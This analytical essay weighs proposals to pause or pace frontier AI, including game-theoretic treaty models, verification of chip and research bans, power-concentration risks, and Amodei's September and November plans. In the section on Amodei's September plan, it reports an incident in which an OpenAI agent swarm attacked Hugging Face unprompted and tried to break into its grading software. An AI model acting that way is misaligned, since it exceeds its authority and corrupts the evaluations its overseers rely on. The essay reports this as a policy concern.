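Gan combines this with a game in which each country gets 2.5 from a joint pause, 3.2 from cheating while the other country keeps waiting, 1.0 from an open race and 0.6 from waiting while the other advances. These payoffs make the game a prisoner's dilemma, so cheating is tempting even when the other side complies. If monitoring produces m detections a month on average, the chance of catching a cheat within w months is 1 − exp(−mw). A country that gets caught ends up in the open race. Cheating stops being worthwhile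 when

exp(−mw) × 3.2 + (1 − exp(−mw)) × 1.0 ≤ 2.5,

which requires mw to be at least 0.383. A shorter response time therefore calls for more intensive monitoring.

Monitoring at intensity m lowers each country's payoff by 27m. Cooperation raises it by 1.5 compared with an open race, so neither country will accept monitoring above 1.5/27, or about 0.056 detections a month. At that intensity they need at least 6.9 months to respond. The follower's catch-up time falls below 6.9 months at month 18.9, after which enough monitoring would lower each country's payoff by more than the pause raises it. The next table shows how far that date moves when the assumptions change.

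| Assumption | Last month at which cooperation is worthwhile |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never |
| The leader takes two months to restart its own work | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader but is still six months behind | never |

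At the start of the pause, a chance of detection of only 32% is enough to deter cheating, because a country that gets caught loses so much. But a country that cheated anyway would go undetected 68% of the time. Lowering that to 10% would take six times as much monitoring, which is more than three times as much as either country would pay for.

The month is weak evidence about any real treaty, because Gan chose the payoffs for illustration. When Gan instead uses the risks of the underlying scenario, in which a race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe, cooperation works only from month 6.1 to 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race is so dangerous that the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to a breach, so its threat to restart is not credible. If a race carries a 28% risk, the pause is worth so much less that cooperation ends almost as soon as it begins.

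Another assumption in the model is that a follower wins something decisive by overtaking a frozen leader. If instead only the first country to reach the final stage of AI development wins, a cheating follower in the main example still loses, because the leader restarts on schedule and gets there first.

The link between compute and response time is more robust than the date. As long as both sides add compute during a pause, a secret project can use more of it, which leaves less time to respond. An agreement that works at first may therefore fail later, even if the visible lead stays the same. This is a reason to limit chip production as well as training, because the response time in the model would stop shrinking if compute stopped growing.

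### What inspectors could detect

Many critics doubt that rivals could check on each other. Muhammad Amir, an international relations researcher, asks in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* whether Washington would accept a freeze if it couldn't confirm that Beijing was observing it. He argues that nuclear weapons require rare materials and visible facilities, while the ingredients of AI are spread across the world economy. He prefers rules that benefit each side whatever the other does, such as requiring a human to authorise any use of lethal force.

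This objection is stronger for algorithms than for chips. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) concludes that inspectors with access to data centres could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately, and could also track new chips from the few factories that make them. It is much harder to confirm that a known data centre is not contributing to a large training run. Inspectors might repeat part of the declared work on computers that both sides trust, but such computers would be hard to establish. They might also attach tamper-resistant devices to the chips, but these devices still need development.

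Scher and Thiergart expect most of the methods they survey to need years of development, but they point out that physical access can often replace missing technology. How much inspectors could verify soon would therefore depend heavily on how much governments let them see.

Research leaves fewer physical traces. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 mechanisms that might help enforce a ban on some kinds of AI research. It cites an estimate that researchers developed about half of the innovations in two leading models with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide, too little for any known method to find reliably. But many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones, and large experiments are easier to detect. Probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI.

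Scher puts most trust in intelligence work and whistleblowers to find secret projects. His model for rewarding whistleblowers is the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays people who report financial crime 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. For companies that declare their work, he favours AI systems that review code and report only possible violations. Inspectors could also check large training runs for unfamiliar methods, which would keep a secret project from using its discoveries on monitored computers. He guesses that a ban would cut frontier research effort to 1–10% of its earlier level, though he calls this speculative.

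Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem. It gets harder as AI takes over more of the research, because a project run by AI needs only chips and a capable model, not human experts who might reveal it. He remains uncertain how easy verification would be.

Earlier treaties give reasons for caution too. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand an inspection of any site at short notice, but none has ever done so. The Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons programme for years after joining a treaty that banned it, as Carlsmith notes, partly because the treaty had no effective way to verify compliance.

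Carlsmith thinks a large coalition could be reasonably confident for at least a few years that nobody was building AI capable of ending the world. He doubts this confidence could last for decades, because algorithms would keep improving. Even a few years of delay would be valuable. In the worked example for the waiting rule, with a starting risk of 20% and safety progress of 10% a year, five years of delay raise civilisation's chance of a good outcome from 80% to 87%, almost half the gain from the full 30 years.

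Cheating also shortens the best wait, because each further year gives a less careful developer another chance to launch first. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that a secret project launches superintelligence first, at a 60% risk of catastrophe. In the example, civilisation should then still wait, but for between 11 and 12 years instead of 30, and the acceptable risk at launch rises from 1% to 6%.

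### Secrets exposed by safety reviews

Rival states would find repeated approval decisions difficult even if nobody cheated. A developer cannot show that its next model is safe without revealing much about how it works. A national regulator can keep this information from competitors, but some of an international body's staff would come from rival countries or might secretly work for them. Carlsmith expects the United States to assume that anything it showed such a body would soon reach China.

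A leak from a safety review could shorten a pause as well as deprive a country of its commercial advantage. If some states continue to work on AI in secret, every method they learn from the review reduces the compute they need. Suppose a paused leader's algorithms need half as much compute as its rivals' do. At the 2024 rate of progress, a rival with a tenth of the leader's compute would take about 35 months to catch up, but only 27 if it obtained the algorithms at the start, which would shorten the pause by eight months.

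One response is to share everything. That would remove the problem of leaks, and it might do little harm if spies could steal the secrets anyway. But the leading country would give up its advantage in algorithms and could not regain it if the agreement collapsed. Carlsmith expects security officials to resist this strongly. Another response is to stop all development, which protects secrets but leaves no way to resume development safely.

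Technology might let evaluators check a model without seeing its details. Scher and Thiergart describe secure computing environments that run only code both sides have approved and keep each side's sensitive data hidden from the other. Evaluators would also need proof that the model they tested is the one the developer uses. Existing chips may not withstand an attack by a well-funded state. Even a secure test is of little use if it can't measure the danger. Using an AI as the evaluator raises a similar problem, because both countries would have to trust it.

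Safety research is easier to protect, because if each country has to present a good safety case for its own systems, it doesn't have to share every safety technique. Sharing would still help the other countries. The need for secrecy therefore threatens the approval process more than it threatens the research that the pause is meant to allow.

These difficulties also make the estimates of how long an agreement can last look optimistic. Gan counts the resources that monitoring uses but not the secrets it exposes. Coe and Vaynman (2020), whom Gan cites, argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can endanger a country. If exposure doubled the burden of monitoring, the two countries in Gan's main example would never start to cooperate.

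### States that refuse

If a government refuses to join an agreement, the others must either let it keep developing frontier AI or put pressure on it. Carlsmith describes a range of possibilities, from a regime that every country joins freely to one that a single country imposes on the rest. The options in between are export controls, offers to share the benefits of AI, cyberattacks and military strikes.

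In 2024, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed that a coalition of democracies use AI to gain military superiority and offer other countries a share of the benefits in return for their support. Hendrycks and colleagues suggested in 2025 that countries might hold each other back by threatening to sabotage dangerous projects. This would not require rivals to agree on anything. But Carlsmith thinks it could be dangerously unstable, since it would stop working once a country had good defences against sabotage.

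Coercion also increases the risk of war, which a pause under the ideal regime would leave unchanged. Attacking another country's data centres could start a war between great powers, and that war could itself become a catastrophe. The safety gained by stopping a project has to outweigh this added risk.

### Concentration of power

Carlsmith's most serious concern about restraint is that it could concentrate power, though he worries less about national regulators. Internationally, no neutral body has enough authority, which creates pressure to merge all frontier work into one project or to let one dominant country enforce the rules. Whoever controlled a merged project would control the world's most capable AI, with no competitor to check them.

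If a regime limited research, inspectors would need to watch a great many people and computers to be highly confident that nobody anywhere was secretly improving algorithms. Scher warns that governments could use some of his mechanisms to suppress dissent or legitimate science. Whistleblower programmes carry little of this risk, which is another reason to prefer them to software that monitors researchers' computers.

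Unrestrained development can concentrate power too. A company or government that won the race might gain the same unchecked control, with no treaty to limit how it used that control. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider whether rivals of the United States might attack it to prevent it from gaining overwhelming power through AI. It is uncertain whether AI could give any country such power, but a strong enough fear of that outcome might start a war.

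The leading government could promise not to abuse its power, but Patell and Guest explain why rivals might not believe it. A government that is too weak to dominate others has little to gain by breaking the promise, but it would have more to gain once it became strong enough. Its leaders or their intentions may also change. The promise is more credible if the government first takes steps that would make domination difficult or impossible, or if rivals are unsure that domination is achievable. A joint pause would also ease rivals' fear of being dominated, so even governments that doubt the danger of losing control of AI might have a reason to support one.

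Carlsmith suggests safeguards for an international regime, such as dividing oversight among independent bodies, requiring those bodies to work openly, and including sunset clauses. But independent bodies may block one another, openness can expose secrets, and a sunset clause can take effect too soon.

The waiting rule can account for the risk that the regime is abused. In the worked example, if the regime adds a 0.4% chance each year of a permanent tyranny that people consider as bad as extinction, the best wait for civilisation falls from 30 years to about 14. If there is also a 1% chance each year that a secret project launches first, the best wait falls to about seven years.

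But tyranny is also possible without the regime. If launching today carried a 10% risk of tyranny as well as the 20% risk of losing control, and preparation reduced both risks by 10% a year, the 14-year wait would lengthen to about 18. Preparation would probably be less effective against tyranny than this assumes. Carlsmith points out that technical knowledge rarely gets worse during a pause, while the balance of power easily can. The case for using a pause to prevent tyranny is therefore weaker than the case for using it to study AI safety.

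### Losing ground to authoritarian states

Restraint could also shift power between countries. Democracies might limit their own companies while authoritarian governments let theirs continue, or agree to a pause that gives those governments time to catch up. In the worst case, an authoritarian state could gain permanent military and economic dominance. Carlsmith thinks people concerned about AI safety have often been too reluctant to admit this danger. Some assume that no one could control superintelligence, so it would hardly matter who built it. He doubts anyone can be confident enough of this to ignore the question.

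In Gan's simulations, the outcome depends heavily on whether the rival joins. Gan assumes that full-speed development by the leader alone has a 75% chance of causing catastrophe, so the comparison between policies is more informative than the percentages. The middle column applies if the first country to finish can then prevent the other's project from causing a catastrophe.

| Policy | Risk if the first to finish ends the danger | Risk if the other project continues |
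|---|---|---|
| Both countries race | 80% | 99% |
| The leader alone caps its monthly risk | 97% | 99% |
| The leader alone pauses for 12 months | 29% | 94% |
| Both countries pause for 24 months | 7% | 79% |

A cap on the leader's monthly risk makes the world less safe here, although it would reduce the leader's own risk if there were no follower. The cap slows the leader most when its systems are very capable, which lets the follower catch up at the most dangerous stage. A 12-month pause at the start works much better, because the leader uses the time for safety research and still stays ahead. If the leader pauses alone for any longer, the follower overtakes it, but a joint pause can last longer without this happening.

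In principle, a joint pause could keep every country in its current position, so the leader would lose nothing. Gan's model shows that this is difficult in practice because the same lead provides less protection as compute accumulates. Leaks from safety reviews would reduce that protection further.

Racing does not reliably protect a lead. It leaves less time for safety work, and a country that loses control of its AI gains nothing from having built it first. Rivals may also steal the technology, or attack before the leader becomes too strong. Export controls can slow rivals down, but Amir notes in an Australian Institute of International Affairs article that a Chinese manufacturer was producing advanced chips within a year of tighter American limits.

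The two-country game indicates when the fear of losing ground should rule out a joint pause. A shared order is worth 0.65 in the game, the same as an even chance of leading or following. If restraint weakens a country's position, the country expects to follow more often. But it should still wait if it has at least a 37% chance of leading, because joint waiting avoids so much extinction risk. If it considers its rival's rule as bad as extinction, it needs at least a 56% chance.

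Two countries that felt this way about each other could not both have a 56% chance of leading, so a pause that only postponed the contest would leave at least one of them better off rushing. An agreement would therefore need to guarantee each country a secure share of power.

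## The ideal as a benchmark for real proposals

Any real agreement will fall short of the ideal regime in several ways. Carlsmith himself calls the idealisation "importantly – indeed, maybe dangerously – distant from the practical reality", so it isn't obvious that people should judge real proposals by it.

Bostrom's late pause shows how the comparison can mislead. Suppose AGI would normally arrive in ten years, but developers could hurry and build it now. The risk of catastrophe starts at 20%. Safety research reduces it at a rate of 5% a year until AGI exists, and at 50% a year for the first year afterwards. People alive today face a background risk of 0.75% a year. The table gives their chance of a good outcome under two plans. If the pause fails, developers launch AGI as soon as it exists.

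| Plan | The pause works | The pause fails |
|---|---|---|
| Hurry to AGI, then pause for a year | 87.2% | 80.0% |
| Take ten years, then pause for a year | 85.3% | 81.5% |

Hurrying gives the best result if the brakes work and the worst if they don't. If the pause is equally likely to work under both plans, hurrying is better only when that likelihood is above 44%. (With the background risk to civilisation, 0.1% a year, taking ten years is better in both columns, so the conflict arises only for those who count mainly the people alive now.)

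### What the ideal helps to separate

Critics often argue that a pause could not be achieved and would be bad if it were. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei's three reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that he believes developers can build it safely. The first reason would not apply in an ideal regime, because authoritarian states would stop too, but the other two still would.

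In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi responds to this ambiguity by repeating the writer Scott Alexander's request that Amodei state whether he would want an indefinite pause that included all the relevant parties. Zvi presumes that he wouldn't, and wants him to say so and defend his other reasons on their own.

Amodei gave part of an answer in an earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). He wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time for alignment. Suppose "greatly" means that two years halve the risk. Under the waiting rule, a two-year wait is then worthwhile for people alive today if the risk starts above about 3%, and for civilisation if it starts above about 0.4%. So unless Amodei thinks the risk is already tiny, his claim, read this way, supports a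 short pause in an ideal world but not an indefinite one.

The ideal also lets us separate the downsides of delay itself from those of carrying it out badly. The next table shows how different imperfections in the regime change the results of the earlier example, which has a starting risk of 20%, safety progress of 10% a year and a background risk to civilisation of 0.1%.

| Imperfection | Length of pause | Chance of a good outcome |
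|---|---|---|
| No restraint at all | none | 80% |
| None (the ideal regime) | 30 years | 96% |
| Each year, a 1% chance that a secret project launches first, at a 60% risk | 11.5 years | 87% |
| Each year, a 0.4% chance of permanent tyranny | 14 years | 89% |
| Political pressure ends the pause after five years | 5 years | 87% |
| Officials refuse to launch until the risk is 0.1% | 53 years | 95% |
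| The secret project and the tyranny together | 7 years | 84% |

Even the ideal regime loses about four percentage points, three to background risk during the wait and one to the AI risk that remains at launch. Better institutions could not recover those four points, but they could recover the seven lost to the danger of tyranny, which is a reason to work on safeguards instead of giving up on restraint.

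In this example, no real pause could gain more than the 16 points between no restraint and the ideal regime. If enforcing a pause raised the chance of a catastrophic war by more than 16 points, improving its other terms could not make it worthwhile.

The table suggests which flaws to fix first. Ending the pause too soon loses almost nine points, while setting too strict a standard loses little more than one. People alive today would rank these two flaws in the opposite order, because at their background risk of 0.75% a year, the five-year pause gives them an 85% chance of a good outcome and the 53-year wait only 67%. The numbers also depend on invented rates for secret projects and tyranny, so the method is more useful than the ranking.

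### Two early comparisons

In October 2023, two supporters of responsible scaling policies used a coordinated world as a benchmark. One of them, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, wrote in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* that a world united around reducing catastrophic risk could do much better than company policies by adopting a lasting, well-enforced global pause that also covered some computing hardware. He thought the effect of a pause in the West alone, with hardware still improving, was much less clear, because development might move to laxer countries and developers would later catch up quickly with the better hardware.

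Christiano concluded that good company policies could provide much of the benefit and prepare the way for regulation. He also thought that governments that shared his view of the danger should already require protective measures. Some of those measures take a long time, so requiring them would often cause a temporary pause.

Karnofsky's *We're Not Ready*, from the same week, has a similar structure. If everyone had shared his views, he would have wanted an immediate global pause on more capable models, the hardware for large training runs and the algorithms that contribute to them. He was unsure whether a partial pause would be good. He supported responsible scaling policies as a robust compromise with people who saw the risks differently.

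Both were right to ask how a partial pause would work without the hardware limits or the other countries, rather than assume it would bring a smaller amount of the same benefit. But their preferred alternative had its own weakness, because it relied on companies to keep their commitments under competition. Less than two and a half years later, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause.

The comparison also reveals a disagreement about how much safety research a pause in 2023 would have produced, which even perfect coordination would leave open. Karnofsky would have paused then if the whole world had agreed. Amodei thinks the idea made little sense at the time because the models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

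### When one condition fails

The economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster explained in general terms why copying part of an ideal can backfire. Their 1956 paper, *The General Theory of Second Best*, concerns an economy that maximises welfare F within the limits of what it can produce, written Φ = 0. At the optimum, for every good i,

Fᵢ / Fₙ = Φᵢ / Φₙ,

where the subscripts mark the effect of slightly more of good i, or of a reference good n. In words, the rate at which people would exchange two goods equals the rate at which the economy can turn one into the other.

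Now suppose something blocks this condition for the first good, such as a monopoly that the government can't remove, so that

F₁ / Fₙ = c × Φ₁ / Φₙ, with c different from 1.

Maximising welfare under this extra constraint adds new terms to the conditions for all the other goods. The old conditions are generally no longer worth meeting, even where the government could still meet them. An economy that satisfies more of the old conditions is also not always better than one that satisfies fewer.

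The same thing happens in the example with the late pause. Before AGI, another year of work at 5% progress is worthwhile for people alive today if the risk at launch would otherwise be above 13%. Hurrying leaves a risk at launch of 12.1% if the pause works, which is too low to justify the extra years of preparation, and 20% if the pause fails, which is high enough. The right speed before AGI therefore depends on whether people can stop afterwards. The ideal plan's speed is easier to copy than its ability to stop, but a government that adopts only the speed makes things worse.

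The objection is strongest where parts of a regime depend on each other. In the table of imperfections, the secret project subtracts nine points and the tyranny seven, but together they subtract 12 instead of about 17, because the best response to both is a much shorter pause. Correcting the ideal for each fault separately would not have given the right length for the pause.

Other parts, such as trained inspectors, honest incident reports and better tests, depend less on the rest. They are useful whether or not a later pause works, provided that people don't take more risks because they have them. Some measures, such as a chip register or a reward for whistleblowers, are worth having only because the world is imperfect. An ideal regime would not need them, so a measure's absence from the ideal is not a reason to leave it out of a treaty.

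### Perfect institutions and real ones

In *Information and Efficiency* (1969), Harold Demsetz, another economist, attacked what he called the "nirvana" approach of comparing existing arrangements with perfect ones. He recommended comparing real institutions with each other instead. He was responding to Kenneth Arrow's argument that markets invest too little in invention. Demsetz argued that governments wouldn't necessarily do better, even if markets fall short of the optimum.

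He described three mistakes behind such arguments: assuming that the alternative works better just because the present arrangement has faults, treating unavoidable costs as waste, and expecting people to behave better than they do. The ideal regime deliberately ignores the cost of inspections and the bias of officials, so anyone who used it as a forecast would make all three mistakes.

In the table above, restraint looks worth 16 points if the ideal regime is compared with unrestrained development. A regime with the secret project and the risk of tyranny gains only four. If the yearly chance of tyranny were about 1.9% or more instead of 0.4%, no pause under that regime would be worthwhile, however good the ideal one looked.

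Demsetz's rule applies equally to opponents of restraint, who have to defend AI development as real companies and governments would carry it out, with racing, secrecy and commercial pressure. Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but Zvi finds no explanation of why the company would recognise this in time and act on it. Assuming that a developer will always stop when it should is as much an idealisation as assuming that a government will always let development resume at the right time.

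### Ranking without an ideal

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen makes a more radical objection. In *What Do We Want from a Theory of Justice?* (2006), he argues that knowing what a perfectly just society would look like is neither necessary nor sufficient for deciding which of two imperfect societies is better. Knowing that Everest is the highest mountain in the world doesn't help in comparing the heights of two others.

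Asking which option is more like the ideal doesn't help either. Options can resemble the ideal in different respects, and the option that resembles it more can be worse. Someone who likes red wine best may still prefer white wine to a mixture of the two, although the mixture is more like red. The plan to hurry and then try to stop is like that mixture if the attempt to stop will probably fail.

Sen is right that governments can compare two proposals without knowing the best possible one, but they still need a way to estimate the value of each. The waiting rule provides one, and it works as well for choosing between a treaty and a national law as for planning a perfect pause. Sen's objection instead undermines the practice of scoring proposals by their distance from the ideal.

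### The ideal as a destination

John Rawls, the philosopher whose work Sen was criticising, used the ideal differently, as a long-term goal. His ideal theory assumes that everyone complies with the principles of justice and that conditions are favourable. In non-ideal theory, he looks for steps towards that goal. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), he requires these steps to be morally permissible, politically possible and likely to be effective.

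A. John Simmons defends this approach in *Ideal and Nonideal Theory* (2010). In reply to Sen's comparison, he argues that climbers who want to reach the highest peak need to know more than which nearby peak is taller, because the taller one may lie on a route that goes no further. Similarly, a reform can make a society more just today but make later progress harder, and people who compare only immediate results may choose such a reform.

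The late-pause example illustrates his point. If both plans had a 70% chance of a working pause, hurrying would be slightly better, at 85.0% against 84.2%. But governments need time to develop the ability to pause. If hurrying left them only a 30% chance of stopping, its value would fall to 82.2%. The slower plan is then better, even though it follows the ideal schedule less closely, because it makes the pause that schedule relied on more likely.

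Simmons's reply requires some agreement on the end goal. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI, and Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) describes the proposed ban as permanent. Carlsmith rejects that aim. Both sides could still cooperate on the ability to stop, which a permanent ban and a temporary pause both require, but they would disagree about how to design approvals.

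The reply also depends on having time for gradual steps. If AI starts to improve itself very quickly, a government may have to use whatever means of slowing it already exist, even if a better system is two years away.

### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking for the means to slow frontier AI. The signatories Simon Willison lists include Amodei, Jack Clark of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI to found Safe Superintelligence. Willison counted 1,324 employees, while Zvi's copy of the text has 1,224.

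As quoted in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the signatories begin by saying that AI could make the future dramatically better but that this is not guaranteed. They say AI companies believe they may be close to automating AI research. Nobody can predict how much that would speed up progress, they write, but there is "a real risk" that capabilities will outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems.

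The signatories think industry, government and society may need "the option to buy time" to deal with new risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight. Competition pressures every company and country not to slow down alone. Fortune (2026) quotes their statement that the world lacks the tools "to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop those technical and governance tools, building on existing work to monitor new models.

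The call for international coordination to pace automated research doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that it doesn't call for a stop or a pause. It asks for a means of slowing down, but only in very general terms, with no list of tools, no deadline and no rule for using them. Zvi supports it on those terms, though he would go somewhat further, and reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it.

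The US government already had some power to hold back individual models. Fortune reports that Anthropic had suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had delayed the full release of another after officials examined its capabilities. The signatories instead wanted a way to slow the whole frontier at once.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma. The employees' letter fits a stag hunt at least as well, because its signatories object to slowing down alone, and their request makes most sense if many of them would accept a slowdown that bound everyone. But their signatures don't show what their companies, or the Chinese government, would do.

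### Amodei's September plan

Amodei's September 2026 essay went further than the letter he had signed. Two developments had convinced him that companies must improve AI more slowly. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. Second, in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being told to, and had tried to break into the software that graded their performance.

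The attack did little economic damage. Amodei fears that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over much of the internet through a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He wants every frontier company to act as if the attack had happened to it.

He proposes three steps, which need not follow strictly in order:

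1. **Embedded evaluators.** Frontier companies give independent experts continuing access, much like that of employees. The evaluators check safety practices, report incidents and examine how the company trains its models as well as the finished products. Amodei cites the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent. Anthropic committed itself to this step without waiting for others.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
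3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

"Pacing" means that companies take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and that outside evaluators confirm they have. Training and technical progress would continue, and Amodei expects progress to still seem fast. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wants voluntary standards alongside legislation because laws take time. He also wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, and to prevent the theft and unauthorised distillation of American models.

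The essay's argument about timing is its strongest part. Amodei thinks researchers can learn an enormous amount about alignment from today's models, which puts the world inside something like felipecalerof's critical window. The steps he proposes are much less definite. The essay sets no rate of progress and no test of whether a company has taken long enough, so evaluators could verify honesty more easily than they could enforce a pace.

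Other company leaders welcomed the plan, but governments did not. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". He also quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which described the plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI and exclude the country from global governance. The plan's combination of cooperation and chip controls gives Beijing some grounds for that suspicion, although the controls also allow the American companies to slow down without losing their lead.

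### The speed limit proposed in November

In his second essay, Amodei outlines the newest detailed proposal, a law for frontier companies based on five principles. Companies would have to assess a new model's risks when they start training it or using it internally, not only at release. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the model and could block its training, internal use or release. Every frontier company would have embedded evaluators.

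The last two principles slow development directly. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successors, except for safety work, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Regulators would also stop companies from training or deploying models above certain capability levels unless safety had improved to match. Amodei prefers these thresholds to caps on compute but proposes no values for them.

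A 90-day wait would limit AI systems that build their own successors to about four generations a year, even if each generation took no other time to develop. A 60-day wait would allow six. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself, as Parekh (2026) notes in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*. A wait that short would allow 26. At the fastest rate of safety progress in the late-pause example, a 90-day delay lowers a 20% risk to about 17.7% and adds less than 0.2 percentage points of background risk. The wait is therefore worthwhile if it delays the next model by the full 90 days, but the delay may be shorter because companies may be able to do other development work in the meantime.

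Anthropic has also postponed the main stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei presents such steps as experiments, so competitors can't rely on them as promises. According to Zvi, embedded evaluators have not received the full access that the companies offered, partly because the companies are protecting trade secrets. The secrecy that makes international reviews difficult has therefore also limited a commitment that looked nearly complete on paper.

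### The US-China dialogue

No American law can bind China, so how much a wider slowdown covers depends on what the two governments agree to. In September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). They also agreed on a channel through which each side can alert the other to serious incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

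Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent set out the American aims on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as expecting the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in command of them. He also stressed that the two countries would keep competing. In September, Trump had said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

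The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for more coordination against AI safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control. The next day, Bessent said the leaders had agreed to involve humans in all military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

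BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) goes further and claims that the two leaders agreed on minimum guardrails for AI safety. The claim deserves caution because BigGo Finance is a news aggregator. Chips and export controls remained in dispute, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). Three days before the meeting, the United States had restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers.

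None of the confirmed steps slows AI development, but they make a later agreement easier. In the two-country game, a government should wait only if it thinks its rival is at least 69% likely to wait too. Shared tests and quick warnings could raise that confidence. They would help less against a secret training run, which neither government would report.

### The proposals side by side

The table compares the main proposals with the parts of the ideal regime. It includes Amodei's November outline because that outline is much more specific than his September essay.

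| Proposal | Timing | Scope | Who decides | Flexibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | halt now, perhaps for decades | training, chips and research | council led by the United States and China | technical body can revise limits; no fixed end | international, starting with the two leading powers |
| Finke | five years, then possible two-year extensions | training compute | member states, advised by a new organisation | conditions written later; exit on four months' notice | China and NATO members |
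| felipecalerof's cap and tax | mainly inside the critical window | research compute and single training runs | public authorities | adjustable rates; higher caps for approved safety cases | companies under governments that adopt it |
| "Pacing the Frontier" | build the tools now; no slowdown yet | automated AI development | left open | left open | international, with US support |
| Amodei, September | slow down now | rate of capability improvement; no halt | companies at first, then governments | steps in any order | one company, then democracies, then others if possible |
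| Amodei, November | 60 to 90 days for each much more capable model | use of AI to build successors; models above safety thresholds | a qualified agency | agency can extend the wait | frontier companies under US law |

Scher and colleagues' proposal comes closest to the ideal in coverage and in stopping dangerous work, but its early halt gives researchers only weaker systems to study. Amodei's timing is better if current models are in the critical window. But like the hurried plan, his plans keep companies at the frontier and depend on their slowing down in time. A US law would bind the current leaders soon, and it could be worth more than a global treaty that governments never sign. How much more depends on how far behind the developers outside the law are.

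The case for including more countries is stronger than a simple comparison of leads suggests. Responding to an earlier essay by Amodei, the Toda Peace Institute argues that a coalition of democracies is too narrow for dangers on the scale he describes. It proposes a United Nations process on verification, a central role for the states most exposed to biological and cyber risks in setting standards, and a body with wide legitimacy to certify the most dangerous systems. Most countries would then no longer be excluded from the decision. But many more governments could delay an agreement, so this approach suits shared standards better than the first emergency limits.

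On scope, Amodei's capability thresholds would cover gains from better algorithms, which weaken a fixed compute cap every year. But a regulator can measure compute far more reliably than capability. While tests improve, felipecalerof's caps on research and single runs could therefore serve as a backstop, though a regulator with perfect tests would not need them.

The employees' letter is furthest from the ideal regime because it would restrain nobody, but by Lipsey and Lancaster's argument, that alone is not a reason to rank it last. The reliable inspections and neutral evaluator it calls for would strengthen every other proposal in the table, and they would cause almost no delay if the danger proved small. The main risk is that governments develop these tools slowly, or treat having them as a reason to speed up AI development.

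All of these proposals are vaguer about lifting restrictions than about imposing them. Finke leaves the conditions to a new organisation, felipecalerof lets an approved safety case raise a company's cap, and Amodei would match thresholds to safety but gives no values. Regulators would then have to decide during the slowdown how much risk is acceptable, under pressure from companies that want to resume and citizens who want proof of safety.
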